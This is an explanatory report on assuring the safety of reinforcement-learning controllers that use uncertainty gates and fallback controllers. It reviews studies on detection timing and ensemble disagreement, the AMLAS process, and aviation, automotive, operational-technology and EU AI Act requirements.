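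The usual gap is conditions that nobody thought to list. *Can you trust your Agent?* (Haider, Roscher and colleagues, 2024) suggests that developers should at least work out how an unknown event could appear in the policy's observations. It might appear as a single reading far from any in the training data, an unfamiliar sequence of readings, or a change in how the system responds to actions.

A detector built for one kind of change can miss another. Haider and colleagues tested three detectors on a simulated robot arm that lifts a box from a table. A simple comparison with individual training states worked best when the box started near the table's edge. When the box was 20 times heavier than in training, a detector that had learned how the arm and box move worked best. The detectors a gate needs therefore depend on the operator's list of possible changes.

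### Detecting departures in time

The robot policy succeeded in 99 of 100 episodes under its training conditions. Haider and colleagues then ran 100 episodes with each of five changes: a larger box, a heavier box, a sphere, an extreme starting position and a moving box. An episode counted as critical if the object fell to the floor, or onto the table from more than 10 centimetres.

All three detectors scored well at telling changed episodes from normal ones, with an average AUROC of about 0.9, but this measure counts an alarm as correct even if it sounds after the box has fallen. Haider and colleagues therefore worked backwards from each fall to find the last moment at which the fallback could have prevented it. By that standard, the best detector gave a timely alarm for 65% of critical events, averaged over the five changes, and the other two did so for 52% and 55%. The detectors also raised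 alarms in 81% to 85% of the changed episodes in which nothing dangerous happened.

For each kind of hazard, the evidence for this claim should therefore compare the warning time with the time the fallback needs. Developers often supply only a detection score like the AUROC, which measures neither time.

### The state that the fallback controller inherits

The fallback in the robot tests was to stop moving the arm. Across the five changes there were 198 critical events, and stopping early enough would have prevented 151 of them. Of the other 47, 41 came from the moving box, which presumably slid off the table by itself.

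The reported detection rates appear to be calculated over all 198 events. If so, the best detector gave a timely alarm for 122 events and missed 29 that the fallback could have prevented. Better detection would help with those 29, but the remaining 47 needed a different fallback. A single success rate for the whole system would not separate missed detections from events the fallback could not prevent.

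An operator can test the claim by starting the fallback controller from the states in which the gate hands over. For simpler plants, engineers can calculate a recovery region, as in the Simplex architecture. More often, the only evidence is the fallback controller's record in ordinary operation. For example, an optimiser that manages a power network well every evening may never have started an evening with empty batteries.

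### The transfer

The system must stay safe while control passes from the policy to the fallback controller. At a traffic signal, the yellow and all-red intervals must run to the end even if the handover comes halfway through them. In a cooling plant, a pump should not jump abruptly because the two controllers choose different settings.

The evidence includes a time budget for calculating the score, starting the fallback controller and, if the fallback is a person, giving them time to understand the situation. Engineers can also inject faults, such as a lost message, a frozen policy, or two controllers both acting as the one in charge. They need to test the return to the policy and many simultaneous handovers, which can exceed the capacity of a shared fallback. Simulation studies usually leave out these problems because they model switching as instant and error-free.

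### Changes after release

A new policy, detector, threshold or road layout can invalidate evidence that was sound when the operator collected it. The operator needs a record of the versions in service and a rule for which tests to repeat after each kind of change. The operator should also monitor the actual handover rate and the hazards discovered later, and compare them with the figures in the safety case.

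The usual gap in a safety case is that it describes an older version of the system. This is hard to avoid if the controller retrains daily, as BCOOLER did. Haider and colleagues argue that design-stage assurance can only be partial and that assurance has to continue during operation.

### A safety argument for an ensemble

*Safety Assurance with Ensemble-based Uncertainty Estimation and overlapping alternative Predictions* (Eilers, Burton and colleagues, 2023) builds part of a safety argument for an ensemble of reinforcement-learning agents. Its broad claim is that the risk of collisions with obstacles is sufficiently low, and the uncertainty estimate is one of several measures that support this claim.

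They also looked for *defeaters*, which are reasons the argument might fail. The definition of the operating environment might be incomplete, or the sensors might perform worse than assumed. Tests might miss rare situations, and the list of possible causes of error might leave something out. Showing that each defeater is unlikely or unimportant increases confidence in the argument. This approach draws attention to weak assumptions that a good test result could conceal.

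The agents move up, down, left or right on a grid of ten by ten squares, with ten obstacles on the way to a goal. Each agent trained separately for a million steps. Eilers and colleagues then added a kind of obstacle that was absent from training, counted how many agents chose each move, and calculated the variance of the four counts. A low variance indicates disagreement. If ten agents all choose "up", the counts are 10, 0, 0 and 0, and the variance is 18.75. If they split 3, 3, 2 and 2, the variance is 0.25.

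A split vote can also be harmless. When the goal lies diagonally from the current position, moving up may be as good as moving right, and the agents may split five to five even though they have all learned how to reach the goal. The variance is then 6.25, which could trigger a false alarm. A traffic-signal policy would have the same problem when two roads have equal queues.

Eilers and colleagues dealt with this by comparing each situation with a familiar version, in which a known obstacle replaces the unknown one. If the variance is 6.25 in the familiar version and 0.25 in the real one, the difference of 6 suggests that the unknown obstacle has confused the agents. If the variance is 6.25 in both, the difference is zero and there is no alarm.

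They averaged the results over all positions of the agent and the unknown obstacle:

| Arrangement | Missed hazards per 1,000 | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| No uncertainty estimate | 41.6 | none |
| Variance of the votes | 3.9 | 11.5% |
| Difference from a familiar version | 2.45 | 11.2% |

The paper shows how the argument could develop using a hypothetical limit of three missed hazards per 1,000. The simple vote count would fail, so the developers would look for the cause, add the comparison and meet the limit. In the paper's table, the comparison cut missed hazards by a factor of about 1.6 relative to the simple count and 17 relative to no estimate, but the text gives these factors as 1.75 and 20.

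These figures support only the claim about detection, and they come from favourable conditions. To replace the unknown obstacle with a known one, the program must already have identified which obstacle is unknown, and that is the hardest part of the problem in real operation. Eilers and colleagues also varied the size of the area in which an alarm counted as correct. For a safety case, assessors should fix that definition before the test.

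Eilers and colleagues assumed that the agent avoids the obstacle whenever an alarm sounds, so their experiment provides no evidence about the fallback or the transfer to it. The robot study, which Burton also co-wrote and which came from the same research institute a year later, tested a real fallback against a deadline and had much worse results. The earlier paper shows well how to structure an argument, but its low rate of missed hazards does not carry over to a road or a grid.

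### AMLAS and its version for reinforcement learning

A developer who starts collecting evidence after training may find that some of it no longer exists. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, therefore combined reusable argument patterns with a process that produces evidence during development. This University of York process has six stages: scope, safety requirements, data, training, verification and deployment. Following it takes a lot of work, and *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), a full AMLAS safety case for an emergency braking system that detects pedestrians, counts 34 pieces of evidence.

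AMLAS relies on datasets, whereas a reinforcement-learning policy generates its own data as it acts. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) replaces the datasets with a training plan, an internal test plan and a verification plan. A separate team writes the verification plan, which the developers cannot see while they work. The requirements for good data instead apply to the simulator, which must reproduce the real dynamics, cover the operating conditions, and provide observations like those of the real sensors.

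Imrie and colleagues demonstrated the process on a simulated delivery vehicle that has to reach a goal while avoiding an obstacle and several unsafe zones:

| Measure | Requirement | Developers' test, 1,000 trials | Independent test, 500 trials | Starts near the obstacle, 250 trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reached the goal with energy left | at least 60% | 60.2% | 60.8% | 57.6% |
| Average time in unsafe zones (steps) | at most 20 | 15.9 | 15.5 | 23.5 |
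| Collisions | at most 10% | 7.6% | 5.4% | 7.6% |

The vehicle met all three requirements in the general tests and would have been approved on those tests alone. In a targeted test that started it near the obstacle, it failed two of the requirements, so Imrie and colleagues concluded that the developers should return to an earlier stage.

The tests in the example also don't match the requirement they are meant to support. The requirement limits any mission to 20 steps in unsafe zones, but the tests report an average, which can be 16 even if many missions exceed 20. The success rate only just passes. A vehicle with a true rate of 59% would score at least 60.2% in about one in five tests of 1,000 trials each. The printed reward formula adds ten points for a collision instead of deducting them. This is probably an error in the paper rather than the software, but an independent reviewer of a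 safety case should catch it.

The adapted process does not treat uncertainty gates separately. Imrie and colleagues mention a safety guard only as a possible repair if the vehicle fails its deployment tests. An operator with a learned gate would have to take it through the same six stages and include a limit on missed hazards in the gate's requirements.

### Who carries the safety claim

Some engineers would prefer not to assure the neural network at all. They think a trusted monitor and a trusted fallback controller can support the whole safety claim, however the network behaves. Haider and colleagues cite a 2019 architecture by Biondi and colleagues, who claimed that only its recovery system needs certification but left the design of the monitor to future work.

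The aviation standard ASTM F3269 applies this idea under the name run-time assurance. In its 2021 edition, a safety monitor, a switch and one or more recovery functions surround a complex function that developers cannot fully verify by the usual methods. Developers must assure these surrounding parts to the level that the hazard requires. This is practical if the monitor checks something well understood, such as height above the ground.

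The objection to an uncertainty gate is that it puts a learned component in the monitor's place. If the gate's uncertainty score is wrongly low, the fallback controller doesn't act, so the gate becomes a safety function and needs assurance itself. ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 technical report on AI and functional safety, assigns AI to usage level A1 if it makes automatic decisions within a safety function. AI outside the safety function belongs to level C if it can still affect that function, for example by triggering it more often. A policy behind a fixed safety guard would therefore be at level C, while a learned gate that protects against a hazard would be at A1. The report describes possible methods but doesn't set requirements. Its planned successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is meant to do so.

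IEC 61508, the general standard for functional safety, gives an idea of how reliable an uncertainty gate would have to be. At its lowest safety level, a protective function that has to act no more than once a year must fail on fewer than one demand in ten. The best robot detector missed 29 of 151 preventable events, or about 19%, which is too many. The grid-world estimator missed about 6% of hazards, which would be low enough if its assumptions held. The gate would also have to meet the standard's rules for how engineers develop the software.

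For a gate that has to act more often, the limit is an hourly failure rate. The lowest level requires fewer than one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours. By the 3/n rule, demonstrating that would take about 300,000 hours without a failure.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) applies a similar principle to AI tools that aviation companies use in their work. According to EASA (2026), a tool may not need qualification if somebody fully and independently verifies its output. If a safety-related activity relies on the output without such a check, the tool needs qualification in proportion to the risk.

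The two views conflict only where the learned gate is the sole protection against a hazard. A safety guard can be enough to support the safety claim for conflicting green lights or an overloaded power line, but perhaps not for batteries that the policy drains too early. An operator who relies on the gate for such a hazard has to prove how often the gate fails to catch it. Alternatively, the operator could claim no credit for the gate in the safety case and use it only to improve performance. The operator would then have to show only that the handovers do no harm.

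### Documents for road vehicles

Carmakers have the most detailed set of standards. ISO 26262 deals with faults in a vehicle's electronics and software. ISO 21448 covers systems that work as designed but are inadequate for a situation, including one nobody foresaw. Haider and colleagues note that some older verification methods, such as measuring how much of the code the tests run, do not work for neural networks.

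ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, extends the principles of both standards to AI in road vehicles. It is a publicly available specification, which has less standing than a full international standard. UL 4600, in its third edition since 2023, applies to autonomous products, mainly driverless vehicles. It requires a safety case and lists the topics it must cover, but does not set a pass mark or prescribe a design. A developer may therefore use an uncertainty gate, but has to argue that it works.

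These documents were not written for roadside signal controllers. A city could still borrow UL 4600's structure, including its emphasis on indicators that show after release whether the safety argument still holds. Compliance alone would not show that a junction is safe.

### Rules in preparation for aviation

EASA's rules for machine learning are still proposals, and they do not yet cover reinforcement learning. The agency published Issue 2 of its AI concept paper in March 2024 and a proposed Issue 3 on 3 June 2026. Its rulemaking task starts from Issue 2, according to EASA's *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*. The first formal proposal, NPA 2025-07, published on 10 November 2025, contains detailed specifications for trustworthy AI.

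Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reports that the proposal covers supervised and unsupervised learning, and that EASA intends to add reinforcement learning later. The agency planned a second proposal for 2026 to add the general framework to the rules for each area of aviation.

EASA also classifies AI systems by the degree of human involvement, from level 0 to level 3. At level 2, a system may decide and act automatically under human oversight, and at level 3 it operates with little or no human intervention in real time. The first proposal addresses levels 1 and 2. A learned speed adviser for air traffic would therefore have to wait for the rules on reinforcement learning. A gated controller that ran without a supervisor would also need rules for level 3.

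Even so, the evidence EASA expects resembles the five claims. Applicants should define the intended function and its limits, and test normal, abnormal and borderline conditions. They should also explain how they will detect declining performance and changes in the data after deployment. EASA adds that a human "in the loop" needs a realistic role, with training, alerts and a way to recover control.

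### Guidance for operational technology

CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) is more directly relevant to operators of power, water and traffic systems. Nine agencies from seven countries, led by the US and Australian cybersecurity agencies, produced this voluntary guide. Operational technology is the equipment and software that control physical processes, and the guide's examples include dams and the automated flow of traffic.

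The guide recommends that operators set thresholds for returning to systems without AI and keep a mechanism that reverts to traditional automation or manual control, which is the basic arrangement of a gated controller. It also recommends that they add the new ways the system can fail to their existing safety procedures, including how to bypass or replace the AI. But the guide does not specify what the thresholds should measure, so either a limit on voltage or a limit on ensemble disagreement would satisfy the recommendation.

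CISA and its partners also advise operators to limit active control by AI without a human in the loop, because problems can escalate before staff notice them. This recommendation is harder to reconcile with learned control, since no person can approve a signal decision every five seconds. The guide's alternative is to add points where a person can intervene, triggered by safety thresholds, changes of state or readings from other sensors. A gate could supply such a trigger, provided the system stays safe until the person responds.

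The guide also warns operators to compare false alarms with the number of real events. Suppose one hour in 1,000 is dangerous, and a gate flags 95% of dangerous hours and 5% of the others. Only about one in 54 flagged hours would then be dangerous. An operator who knows only the 95% figure would expect most alarms to be real.

CISA and its partners advise buyers to write contracts that let the operator disable AI features and require the vendor to report any sign that the AI may take inappropriate action. For a gated controller, an operator could also require the vendor to disclose the uncertainty threshold and the test results behind it, and to give notice of every retraining. The agencies found that international AI standards mostly suit ordinary information technology, which limits their usefulness here.

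### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act's legal duties do not yet apply to these systems. The 2026 Digital Omnibus, an amending law that entered into force on 27 July, postponed them (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026). High-risk uses listed in the Act itself, including critical infrastructure, must comply from 2 December 2027. AI in products already covered by EU safety laws has until 2 August 2028. Aviation and road vehicles are handled separately, through changes to their own regulations. EASA presents its 2025 proposal as a response to the Act's requirements for high-risk systems.

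The list of high-risk uses includes AI intended as a safety component in managing road traffic, critical digital infrastructure, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. The text adopted in 2024 defines a safety component as one that performs a safety function or whose failure endangers people or property. A control policy for a busy junction or a power network could meet the second condition.

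Recital 55, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, points to a narrower reading. It describes safety components as systems that directly protect infrastructure or people but are not necessary for the infrastructure to function. Its examples are water-pressure monitoring systems and, in data centres, fire-alarm control systems. A junction needs some controller to function, so the policy might fall outside this description. A gate fits the description well because its purpose is protection and the signals would still work without it. Recitals guide the interpretation of an article but cannot override it, so an operator should not rely on the narrower reading alone. A controller that only cools a shopping centre would probably not be on the list under either reading.

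Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of the tendency to trust it too much, override its output, and stop it in a safe state. For a signal controller, that state would be an ordinary signal program, since switching the lights off would create a new hazard. A stop button therefore requires a working fallback controller to run that program.

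Article 15 of the EU AI Act, on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, requires high-risk systems to be as resilient as possible to errors and faults. Developers may achieve this through redundancy, including backup or fail-safe plans, so the article permits a fallback controller but does not require one. It does not mention uncertainty gates or set a limit on missed hazards. An operator could not satisfy it just by installing a gate, because the gate has to make the system more resilient in practice.

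Under the Act, the provider of a critical-infrastructure system checks its own compliance and does not need an outside assessor's approval. A substantial modification requires a new assessment, but if a system keeps learning in service, changes that the provider described in advance and covered in the original assessment do not count as substantial. A provider that wants to retrain a controller every night would therefore have to specify beforehand how far the policy, the ensemble and the threshold may change, and show that the system stays safe throughout that range.
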